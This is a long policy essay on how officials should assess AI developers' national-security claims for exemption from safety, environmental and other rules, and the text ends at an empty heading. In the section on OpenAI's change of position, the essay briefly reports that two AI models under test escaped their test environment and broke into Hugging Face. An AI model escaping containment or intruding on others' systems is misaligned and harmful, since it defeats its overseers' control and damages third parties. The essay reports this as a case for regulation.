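# How governments should respond when an AI developer cites national security to seek exemption from regulation

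## What developers ask for when they cite national security

An exemption is a decision that a rule does not apply to a named person, facility or system that it would otherwise cover. National security is one of the oldest reasons governments grant exemptions. Those seeking one argue that obeying the rule would expose a secret or slow down work on which the country's defence depends. Defence contractors and telephone companies have made this argument for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make it too, about laws on safety reporting, pollution, copyright and liability.

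OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent the White House a proposal on 13 March 2025, when officials were drafting a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that AI companies tell the federal government about their models' risks and capabilities on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would do this through a single "front door", perhaps a rebuilt US AI Safety Institute, that the Department of Commerce would oversee. In return, participating companies would get protection from liability and relief from state AI rules. That relief would come through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which Lehane conceded in a footnote would take an act of Congress.

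Lehane based the security case on competition with China. He argued that the American lead in AI was narrow and shrinking, citing R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he rated it no better than several American models. He added that an authoritarian state can marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly. He also argued that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so American companies bear the cost of compliance. On copyright, he argued that if Chinese developers are free to train on anything and American developers are not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

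The request for relief from state law rests mainly on the claim about one-sided costs. That claim is sound, but its force depends on how heavy the costs are, and the submission gave little evidence of that. Lehane put numbers on other delays, citing ten years or more for some power lines and a year or longer for the clearance that lets a company do secret work. For state AI law he gave only a count of bills, 781 so far that year, which is weak evidence of what any one of them would cost a developer. The harm from state frontier safety laws was still a forecast. The only such measure he named was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, and no state enacted a frontier safety law until September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

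### OpenAI's change of position

California's next attempt was SB 53, a milder bill that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. While the legislature was considering it, Lehane (2025) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, that did not name the bill. He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane repeated the China argument and asked Newsom to imagine if state rules had encumbered California's aerospace industry during the Space Race, but Newsom signed SB 53.

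A year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In July 2026 two models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. On 21 August the company called for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they could bypass another organisation's security and access its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity duties throughout development.

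Some readings of the reversal are less flattering to OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who thinks the new duties could form a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary. In May, before the break-in, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described the company's work in state capitals as a "backup strategy" for a federal campaign that was going badly. By September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) was listing SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which is hard to reconcile with press accounts of its lobbying in 2025.

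OpenAI kept its request for preemption but changed what it offered in return. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal scheme in which the most capable models would have to undergo a government evaluation before release, large developers would hire outside auditors every year, and liability law would contain no "blanket safe harbors". Congress would then displace state laws on the same risks. In 2025 the company had offered voluntary cooperation for much the same relief. The United States was still competing with China in 2026, so an official who had accepted the 2025 argument as a fixed fact about security would have given up safeguards that OpenAI itself later supported.

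### Five different requests

Developers have cited national security as a reason for at least five different requests, so an official cannot tell from the phrase alone what a developer wants.

| Request | What would change | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Release from a duty | The rule stays, but this developer or project need not obey it | A national security waiver from federal environmental review for AI infrastructure |
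| Secrecy | The developer still acts, but fewer people learn what it did | Strong protection for whatever a developer tells its federal testers |
| Immunity from lawsuits | People whom the developer harms cannot recover their losses | Liability protection for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme |
| Displacement of one government's rules by another's | A whole body of law gives way, for every developer it covered | A federal law that stops states from regulating the security of frontier models |
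| Transfer to a friendlier supervisor | A different agency does the checking | Federal evaluation by a body that can recommend changes but cannot block a release |

Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. If the developer has been released from its duty to report, it doesn't have to tell anyone. If it is allowed to report in secret, it tells a few officials and the patients never find out. If it has immunity, the facts are public but the hospital has to cover its own losses. If federal law has displaced the state's reporting rule, the outcome depends on what Congress put in its place, which might be a better rule or none. If oversight has been transferred to another agency, the developer still has to report, and the outcome depends on what that agency can do.

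Developers tend to ask for several of these together. The March 2025 submission sought "liability protections including preemption", which treats immunity and displacement as one request, although a state could lose its power to regulate frontier models while injured people kept every right to sue. The letter to Newsom combined displacement with a transfer, since a developer that satisfied EU or US federal authorities would no longer have had to satisfy California's.

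It can be hard to tell whether a developer is asking for a friendlier supervisor. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate models. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House gave the job to the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence. Preferring civilian scientists to an intelligence agency is not a sign of bad faith, but the supervisor's powers are more telling than its identity. Under OpenAI's June plan, CAISI could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

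A developer that says it "cannot discuss" something may mean that the information is classified, that it is a trade secret, or that it is sensitive. Information is classified only when a government official with the authority to do so has formally restricted it to people the government has cleared. A company's training methods may be trade secrets and its security arrangements may be sensitive, but the company cannot classify either by itself.

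### The rules at stake in late 2026

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's was in force at the beginning of December 2026.

- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with $500 million or more in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and describe how they protect their models from theft. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
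- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and it follows California's law closely. The two define catastrophic risk identically, with thresholds such as 50 or more deaths, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets out.
- Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the enacted laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives two start dates: 1 January 2027 for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, and 1 January 2028 for the safety frameworks and the audits.
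- The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2025 as the start of its duties for general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

Laws that were not written for AI also apply to developers. Environmental statutes govern the power plants that supply data centres (xAI's gas turbines near Memphis have led to a long dispute over air permits). Competition law limits what rival developers may agree to, which is one reason OpenAI asks in its June plan for "legal certainty" when developers collaborate on safety. Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks.

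The federal government has been trying to remove some state AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold grants. Six months later, the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had done either (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, 2026). Members of Congress have circulated drafts that would go further. A House proposal would preempt state laws for three years. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would override state laws while giving federal officials power to stop a model's release. Neither the executive order nor the draft bills preempt state law, so a developer cannot yet cite them as an exemption from SB 53.

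### Why these requests are hard to judge

The developer usually knows far more about its system than the official does. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, California had no right to a report, and OpenAI's own account was the main source for what its models had done. Officials would naturally turn to the same company for evidence of how much a monitoring duty slows research. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That may well be true, but an outsider has no obvious way to tell how much of the cost and delay came from the safeguards and how much from everything else the company was doing that summer.

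The company's financial interests favor the same policies as its security argument. In its March 2025 submission, the company asked for relief from state rules and, in the same list, for "glide paths" to government contracts. It also requested faster purchasing, quicker clearances and public funding for models that the government would train on classified data. The claim about China could still be true, but the company would have had reason to make it either way, so its making the claim is weak evidence.

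The evidence needed to judge a developer's claim may be classified. If a developer tells a state regulator that publishing a report would help a foreign intelligence service, the regulator may have no one with clearance to read the assessment behind that claim. It would then have to accept or reject the claim without seeing the evidence.

A federal official has better access to secrets, but the federal government may be the developer's customer. A military or intelligence agency that relies on a model wants it delivered and improved without interruption, so it will tend to see a safety rule much as the developer does. The agency's support for an exemption then looks like independent confirmation, even though the agency has an interest in the outcome. The White House also has a stake. According to the Associated Press, Trump has justified his campaign against state laws by citing the race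 with China, the same argument developers make.

Governments should still grant some requests. A full public account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for the next attacker. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would help a thief. *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* (林, 2026), a report from Taiwan, notes that SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents on national security grounds if they explain why. The law also requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, which makes little sense for a model that an intelligence agency has commissioned for secret work.

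Another argument is about competence. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) contends that states should not have to manage national security risks, because federal experts have the necessary resources and access to classified systems. This is plainly right for some tests. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon means comparing its answers with facts that no state employee may lawfully see. But the argument applies only to testing. California needs no clearance to receive a notice, within 15 days, that a developer has lost control of a model, so the case for federal testing does not justify exempting developers from state reporting.

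One request in the March 2025 submission is an example of a more checkable claim. Federal agencies generally cannot use a cloud service until it passes a security review called FedRAMP. Lehane said this takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent, with no clear evidence that it protects government data better. He proposed a temporary waiver that would let agencies test AI tools about a year sooner, with vendors still subject to FedRAMP's continuous monitoring. The developer stood to gain from this request too, and Lehane may have been wrong about the protection. But he named the rule, gave a figure for the delay and specified which safeguard would remain, all of which an official could check.

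## Finding out whether the law allows the exemption

An official who receives a request for an exemption should check whether the law allows one before examining the facts. Statutes are public, so a state regulator without a security clearance can read them as easily as a federal regulator can. If no law permits the exemption, the official can refuse the request without assessing the developer's claims about China or foreign spies.

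Five questions cover most of the check, and it helps to take them in order.

1. Which rule does the developer want relief from? The name of a law isn't enough, since a good reason for lifting SB 53's publication duty may have no bearing on its reporting duty.
2. Which government made the rule? As a starting point, only that government can lift it.
3. Which provision permits an exemption? It may be in a different law from the rule itself. A request for secrecy, for example, could turn on the Atomic Energy Act or on a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention.
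4. Who may use the provision? The US Clean Air Act reserves its national security exemption for the president, so a letter from a general would not do.
5. What must that person find first? A formal finding that national security requires or justifies an exemption is a security determination. Some laws accept a bare one, while others demand stated facts, or proof that a milder measure would fail.

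An official might easily overlook the third question when the security case sounds strong. If no provision permits the exemption, the developer is asking for a new law, and the official should send the request to the legislature.

### Why citing national security creates no power

A recent US case about tariffs shows how courts handle this question. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that gives the president extensive powers in an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the statute does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).

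The Supreme Court claimed only the authority to interpret the statute, so its tariff ruling did not depend on whether the emergencies were real. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes the majority: "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs." An official can handle a developer's request the same way, by accepting everything it says about the threat for the sake of argument, then asking which law allows the exemption.

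Unlike importers who pay an unlawful tariff, a developer that receives an unlawful exemption has no reason to sue. The people whom the rule protected may not know about the exemption, or may be unable to show a court that it harmed them. The official who handles the request may therefore be the only person who checks whether the exemption is legal.

### When a federal agency wants to lift a state rule

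A developer with a federal customer may ask that customer to tell a state that the state's rule does not apply. The leading case is about telephone equipment. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted states to use its depreciation method when they set prices for in-state calls. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Congress had left in-state service to the states, but supporters of the FCC argued that state methods would recover costs too slowly and discourage investment in the whole national network.

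In *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the states. It wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to override a state's law, until Congress gives it power. The Court accepted that a state rule must give way when it obstructs what Congress set out to do, but it would not let the agency override the states merely because the agency thought that doing so would serve a federal policy. A developer who says that state reporting rules obstruct the race with China is making much the same argument as the FCC's supporters, and needs a statute for the same reason.

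But Congress can delegate this power. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a federal agency's regulations can displace state law if the agency properly adopted them under a statute. So when a federal agency tells a state not to enforce its law, the state should ask for both the statute that authorizes the agency and the regulation the agency made under it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, came close to this line in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The FTC argued that Colorado appeared to be forcing companies to alter their models' output for ideological ends. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission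 has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

That answer is a little too broad, since a state law that required companies to deceive their customers might well conflict with the federal ban on deception. The better objection is that a policy statement only gives the agency's view of the law. Even if that view is correct, it concerns what models tell their users and would not excuse a developer from reporting a break-in. No court has tested the view against Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company xAI both sued over the act, but Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled.

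Suppose a Pentagon official writes to California that a developer need not report an incident because its model supports a defence programme. The letter cannot cancel the duty to report unless Congress has given the Pentagon that power or California's own law provides for such a request, though it may contain good reasons for handling the report carefully. The Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations, but a private company isn't exempt from a general law just because it works for the government.

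Congress could change the answer by preempting state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. On 19 November 2026, however, Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A state duty barred under the bill could therefore survive under the outline, so an official would need to read the enacted text, not a summary of the bill.

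Agencies that want to be stricter face the same limit. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for frontier models. The paper relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance.

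### The US securities exemption

Congress wrote one of the more careful national security exemptions into the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, which bans American companies from bribing foreign officials. The act also requires companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. If a company secretly buys an aircraft for an intelligence agency, an accurate ledger entry could reveal the operation.

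The exemption, now 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(3), requires a specific, written directive from the head of a federal department or agency responsible for national security, who must have the president's authority to issue it. The directive must set out the facts and circumstances that call for the exemption. Anyone who acts on it in cooperation with the agency head has no duty or liability under the accounting rules for that act. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. The agency head must keep a complete file of directives and, every 1 October, send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of what the directives in force over the past year covered.

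The exemption lifts only the bookkeeping and control duties. The ban on foreign bribery in the same 1977 act has no matching exception. If a listed AI developer built a secret tool for an intelligence agency, a directive could let it disguise the payments in its accounts, but would not excuse it from a state's incident reporting law or from telling investors about a material risk in its public products.

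The design has weaknesses. The provision does not require anyone to inform the company's shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the accounting rules. The committees receive only a summary of the directives. Congress had also considered a narrower test. A draft from April 1977, in the archive of the SEC Historical Society, would have applied the exemption only where following the accounting rules would disclose, or would be likely to disclose, classified information. The enacted version dropped that condition, so an agency head must state facts but need not show that following the rules would reveal classified information.

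### The EU exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that companies or governments market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private developers as well as ministries (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

This is an exclusion from the law's scope, and it applies without a request. Nobody has to sign a directive, state facts or renew anything, and the article requires no record that an inspector could later read. An American official can ask a company for its directive and check the date, but a European regulator has no such document to request and has to find out what the system is for.

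The lawmakers gave their reasons for the exemption in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the articles. They considered public international law the more suitable framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI. For national security, they cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves the subject to each member state, and the special needs of security work.

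### One model sold to the public and to a defence ministry

The difficult cases involve a developer with both civilian and military customers. For example, a company might sell a chatbot to the European public and also supply a defence ministry with a modified version of the underlying model for planning military operations. The recital settles how the law applies in most of the situations that could follow.

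| What happens | Does the act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the chatbot to the public | Yes | The system has a civilian purpose |
| The developer supplies the modified version only to the ministry, for military planning | No | Its purpose is exclusively military |
| The ministry buys the ordinary chatbot and plans operations with it | Yes for the product, no for the ministry's use | Military use of a civilian system falls outside the act, but the civilian product does not |
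| The ministry lends the modified version to the police | Yes, for the police work | Law enforcement is not an excluded purpose, and the body using the system must make sure it complies |
| The developer markets the modified version to the ministry and the police | Yes | A mixed purpose keeps the system inside the act, and the developer must make sure it complies, though the ministry's military use stays outside |

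In these cases, whether the act applies depends on how a version is used, not on whether it has been modified. The act covers even a heavily altered version if the police are using it, but exempts an unaltered one while soldiers use it to plan operations. The developer therefore cannot use its defence contract to justify no longer complying for the public chatbot.

The act also treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it. Article 2(1), in INNOQ's copy of *Article 2*, covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market as well as those that supply systems, but the exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems. So the developer's duties for the public model, such as documenting it, continue whatever the ministry does with its own version.

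The law is less clear if the developer gives the ministry only a modified model and the ministry's engineers build the system. The literal wording of the exclusion does not cover this case. But Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work, and a ministry would surely rely on that. The ministry probably has the better argument if it is the only one to receive the model.

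Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that companies supplying both national security and civilian markets will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the act and one that does not. This seems overstated, since a developer could sell the same compliant system to everyone. Her doubt that a separate non-compliant product would be profitable is more convincing. She also notes that data protection law can still apply to a system outside the AI Act, for instance where an internet provider originally collected the personal data.

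The boundary between national security and police work also causes trouble. EU judges describe national security as protection against threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country, and they distinguish these threats from the general and permanent risk of serious crime. As Vogiatzoglou notes, a developer can't apply that distinction when it puts a product on the market. A tool for finding terrorist networks may go to an intelligence service first and later help detectives with a drugs case.

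### How the EU court has treated security claims

The AI Act's exclusion is broad partly because the EU's Court of Justice had been reading such exclusions narrowly. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), a campaign group challenged the British practice of ordering phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Britain, supported by other governments, argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the relevant directive excluded state activities concerning national security.

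The court rejected this in October 2020. It reasoned that the exclusion covered only what the state does itself. When a government orders a company to hand over data, the company is processing the data, and the directive governs that processing. A government could still limit privacy for security, but only under EU law's conditions, including that the measure be strictly necessary. Sending everyone's records to the agencies failed that test. *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), the court's press release on this ruling and a related one on French and Belgian cases, explains that states facing a serious threat to national security may still order companies to retain such data for a limited time.

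Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion may conflict with these rulings because it covers private companies too. If she is right, the court could narrow it. But the rulings depended partly on the wording of the privacy directive. The judges contrasted that directive with an older data protection law, whose exclusion applied regardless of who handled the data, and the AI Act's wording is closer to the older law's. Until the court decides, officials have to apply the exclusion as it stands, and a developer whose business depends on it is taking a legal risk.

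*Commission v Austria* (C-187/16) is about proof. Without inviting competing bids, Austria had given the Österreichische Staatsdruckerei, the privatised former state printing office, the contracts for printing its passports, identity cards and other official documents. Austria wanted to keep the work in one place, supervise it closely, secure the supply and protect confidential information, and it claimed that its essential security interests justified awarding the contracts this way. Kokott (2017), in her opinion as adviser to the court, took a strict view of that claim.

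In March 2018 the court accepted that such interests can matter but ruled against Austria. It held that a state relying on a security exception must show that the exception is necessary and that it could not have protected the same interests within a competitive tender. Austria could have vetted the bidders and written secrecy duties and inspection rights into the contract. Sanchez-Graells, in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control?*, reads the judgment as a reluctance to excuse a direct award when the state could easily recreate its safeguards with another supplier. The EU's 2014 procurement directive contains much the same test, which is whether "less intrusive measures" would protect the state's security interests.

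The Austrian test suits many requests from AI developers. If a developer wants to be exempt from a reporting duty because the report would contain secrets, the official can ask why a confidential report would not be enough. But the test applies to laws that allow an exception only when it is necessary. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition, so a regulator may ask whether a system is exclusively for defence but has no clear basis for demanding proof that the ministry needed the system to be outside the act.

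### The governments' argument that security is theirs to judge

European governments have long objected to this kind of scrutiny. Article 4(2) of the treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, which they read to mean that EU judges should not intervene. Another treaty provision, Article 346, says that no state has to supply information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The words "it considers" suggest that the choice belongs to the state. There is also a practical case for leaving the decision to ministers, who receive intelligence that judges do not see and can be removed by voters if they leave the country exposed.

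The argument is persuasive on whether a threat exists and how serious it is. It is weaker on what a law means, because the governments agreed to the EU's laws and could have written wider exclusions into them, as they did with the AI Act. If each government could also decide how far an exclusion reached, a ministry could exempt ordinary policing or border control from the act by calling it national security.

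Even at its strongest, the argument protects governments' choices. A developer has no national security powers of its own, and Article 2(3) preserves only those of the member states and the bodies they entrust with security tasks. A company that relies on this provision should be able to name the state that gave it the task and describe the task.

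## Testing the claim that a rule harms national security

After finding a law that permits an exemption, an official should check the developer's facts. The claim that a rule harms national security is too broad to check directly, but the official can divide it into five narrower questions and investigate each one.

1. What specific harm does the developer expect? An official can't do much with "America will fall behind", but can look into a claim that a foreign spy service would learn where the company stores its model weights.
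2. Which duty would cause the harm? Only that duty is a candidate for relief.
3. What evidence shows this? It might be a log of late deliveries, a record of an earlier leak or an intelligence assessment.
4. Would a less restrictive alternative avoid the harm? That means a measure that protects the same secret or operation while removing less of the rule.
5. What would the exemption cost the people whom the rule protects?

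Few laws require answers to all five questions. Austria lost its passport-printing case on the fourth, while the EU AI Act's defence exclusion does not require an answer to it. An official with discretion over a request can still ask the developer all five and refuse if the answers are poor.

The developer should supply the evidence, because it has the records. The larger the exemption it requests, the more evidence it should provide. When the military needs a model within hours, there is no time for a study, so a phone call could be enough to justify a few days' relief from one duty. A phone call should not be enough to justify a two-year exemption from a whole law.

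### Rivalry with China

Developers' best-known argument is that safety rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. Advanced AI might decide future wars, and a country that comes second may not get another chance. Developers use their current models to help build the next ones, so a one-month delay now could grow into a longer one later. Nobody can prove in advance that a particular rule will make the United States lose the race, and by the time anyone could, it would be too late to act. If China did win, the people whom safety rules protect would suffer along with everyone else.

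This reasoning is too broad because it would treat anything that costs a developer money, including taxes, as a security threat. An official therefore has to ask how much a particular duty delays the developer. Reporting an incident to California within 15 days takes some staff time but doesn't delay a training run. A compulsory evaluation before release could delay a model for weeks. The developer can measure both effects from its own records without predicting who will win the race, so the difficulty of that prediction doesn't excuse a lack of figures.

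A developer may reply that no single duty causes much delay, but that together they do. This is a fair point, but it supports a review of all the duties rather than an exemption. The developer could list the delay each duty causes, and the government could relax those that cause the most delay for the least safety benefit. The list should include delays unrelated to safety law, such as the long waits for power lines and security clearances that OpenAI complained of in March 2025. If a reporting duty delays a developer by two days, faster clearances would do more to help it compete.

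Some safety duties also help the United States compete. If thieves copy a developer's model weights, the developer can lose its lead, however fast it trained the model. A company that cites China when it seeks exemption from a security duty should have to explain why the duty doesn't protect the lead it is worried about losing.

### Disclosure that helps attackers

The claim that publishing incident reports can harm national security is a good argument for secrecy. Suppose a model breaks out of a test through a flaw in widely used software, and the law requires a public report within 15 days. Other companies may not have fixed the flaw by then, and even a blacked-out paragraph may show an attacker where to look. A foreign intelligence service can also piece together details from several reports that each looked harmless, and nobody can take back a published report.

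But all of these harms come from publication. The developer could send the full report to the regulator in confidence and publish a shorter one once the problem is fixed. SB 53 already works partly this way, since incident reports go to the state and developers may redact the documents they publish. A developer that wants to be exempt from reporting altogether has to show that even a confidential report would do harm.

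The developer might say that state computers are easier to break into than its own. That could well be true, and the regulator should take it seriously. One answer is to keep the technical details out of the state's files. The developer could describe in its notice what happened and how serious it was, and an official could read the rest at the developer's office.

Keeping a flaw secret creates its own security risk, because other developers can't guard against a flaw they don't know about, and attackers may already have found it. An official should ask who else is exposed to the same flaw before agreeing to keep it secret.

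### Delay to military use

An army in combat may need a new version of a model within hours, perhaps to recognise an unfamiliar kind of drone. If the developer has to wait for a civilian evaluation, soldiers will fight with the old version and some may die as a result. The army also knows its own risks better than a civilian evaluator, and it routinely accepts dangers that no regulator would allow in a consumer product.

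When a developer claims that a rule delayed the delivery of a new version to the army, the harm is specific and the evidence should be easy to find. The developer and the army can show when the version was ready, when the rule allowed delivery and which operation had to wait. If they can't produce any dates, the official has reason to doubt that the rule delayed anything.

The strength of the claim also depends on which duty the developer wants to avoid. Evaluating a model before delivery can delay it, so the developer may have a strong case for relief from that requirement but none for relief from a duty to report incidents afterwards, which cannot cause a delay. Evaluators could still test the model after the army has received it. The exemption would cover that version and that customer, and the public chatbot would stay under the ordinary rule.

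The army also needs its AI models to be safe. A model that mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher can get civilians killed, and one that mistakes a friendly drone for an enemy can endanger the soldiers who requested the model. In a real emergency, the official should still grant a short exemption first and examine the records afterwards.

### Conflicting state laws

A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly make a separate version for Illinois. During a break-in, staff who should be containing the damage may instead be filling in forms for three states with different deadlines. Each state office then holds a copy of a sensitive report, so spies have three targets. In the worst case, one state could require what another forbids. Defence is a federal responsibility, so it seems odd for states to add to the burden.

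Much of the complaint about conflicting laws is about expense. Two laws conflict when a company can't obey both. If it can satisfy both by following the stricter one, the laws only add to its costs. California and New York even define catastrophic risk identically. A developer that finds a real contradiction can quote the two provisions side by side, and an official can check it in an afternoon.

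The argument about spies is stronger, because more copies of a report mean more chances of a leak. The states could address this by accepting the same form and storing it in one secure place, which would also save time during an emergency. Lifting the state reporting duties before Congress has replaced them would leave the public worse off, because developers might then not have to report incidents to any government.

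### A comparison with invented numbers

An official can use simple arithmetic to find which question deserves the most attention. For example, a developer might find a serious flaw in one of its models and want relief from a duty to publish a report about it. The numbers in this example are invented, and their unit could be millions of dollars or any other measure that covers losses on both sides.

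If the developer publishes everything, there is a 5% chance that an attacker uses the report to cause a loss of 100, so the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the loss) is 5. If the developer files the report in confidence, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected loss to 0.5. But outside researchers can then no longer check the developer's account, so the example adds 1 for lost public scrutiny.

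A full exemption leaves no report to leak. But it also means no outsider checks whether the developer has fixed the flaw, which adds a 2% chance of an undetected failure with a loss of 400.

| Option | Expected loss from a leak | Expected loss to the people the rule protects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the report | 5% of 100 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| File it in confidence | 0.5% of 100 = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
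| Grant a full exemption | 0 | 2% of 400 = 8 | 8 |

Confidential filing is the best option, with the lowest total in the table. The exemption is worse than publishing everything, even though the table leaves out the 1 that lost public scrutiny would add to the exemption's total.

Different inputs would favour the exemption:

- The chance of an undetected failure could be much lower. Below 0.375%, or just under 4 in 1,000, the exemption costs less than confidential filing. This might be true if a federal evaluator already checked the same flaw, so that the state's rule added little.
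- The failure could be less serious. If it would cost less than 75, the exemption wins even with the chance still at 2%.
- The secret could be worth more. If a leak would cost more than 1,400, even a 0.5% chance of one is enough to favour exemption. A report that revealed a military operation under way might be an example.

A higher chance of leaks would not be enough by itself to justify the exemption. Even if confidential filing were as risky as publication, its total would be 6, still less than the exemption's 8. The secret would also have to be more damaging. With a possible loss of 1,000 and a 1% chance of a leak, the total for filing would be 11, and the exemption would be the better option.

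The official could then look for a better alternative. Suppose having someone with a security clearance read the report at the developer's office cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%. The expected loss from a leak would be 1 and the total would be 2, so the exemption would again be the worse option.

Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and the developer's guesses will usually be better informed than the official's, but the exercise still shows where to press for evidence. In the original example, the result depends mostly on how likely an undetected failure is and how much damage it would do, and a developer could discuss foreign spies at length without addressing either.

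### The Clean Air Act exemptions

Since 2025 the US government has accepted many security claims with very little checking. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits toxic air pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Under section 112(i)(4), the president may exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years, and may renew the exemption, after finding that the technology to implement the standard is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. The president must also report each exemption to Congress. The provision dates from 1970, and no president used it before Donald Trump did in April 2025.

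The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to apply for exemptions by email. It announced the offer on 12 March 2025 with a deadline of 31 March, but did not publish a web page explaining the process until 24 March, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute* (2025). The fund, which is one of the groups suing over the exemptions, obtained internal EPA records and summarises them in the paper. It describes a rushed process led by political appointees, with career staff unsure what evidence companies should send.

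Independent reporting supports much of this. ProPublica obtained at least 3,000 pages of emails to and from the inbox and found that the White House did not seek input from the EPA's scientists. The EPA told reporters that it "played no role in the determinations" and had only forwarded requests to the White House.

One request came from the Scrubgrass Reclamation Company, whose power plant in western Pennsylvania burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Its asset manager argued that the country's security depended on the plant's ability to meet environmental rules cheaply. The president approved the exemption 11 days later. The company's letter also cited grid reliability, a more serious argument. An official could have asked how much power the grid would lose if the plant closed, how much of that power went to bitcoin, and whether the pollution rule would force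 the plant to close.

Formosa Plastics had a better case because it named a product people need and a reason for delay. It told the EPA that plastic from its Baton Rouge plant goes into products such as blood bags, and that it needed more time to design and install equipment. But the company also asked for relief from "performance testing, monitoring, recordkeeping and reporting requirements". A shortage of equipment might justify a later deadline for installing it, but it's much harder to see how keeping records would interrupt the supply of blood bags.

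### Nearly identical findings

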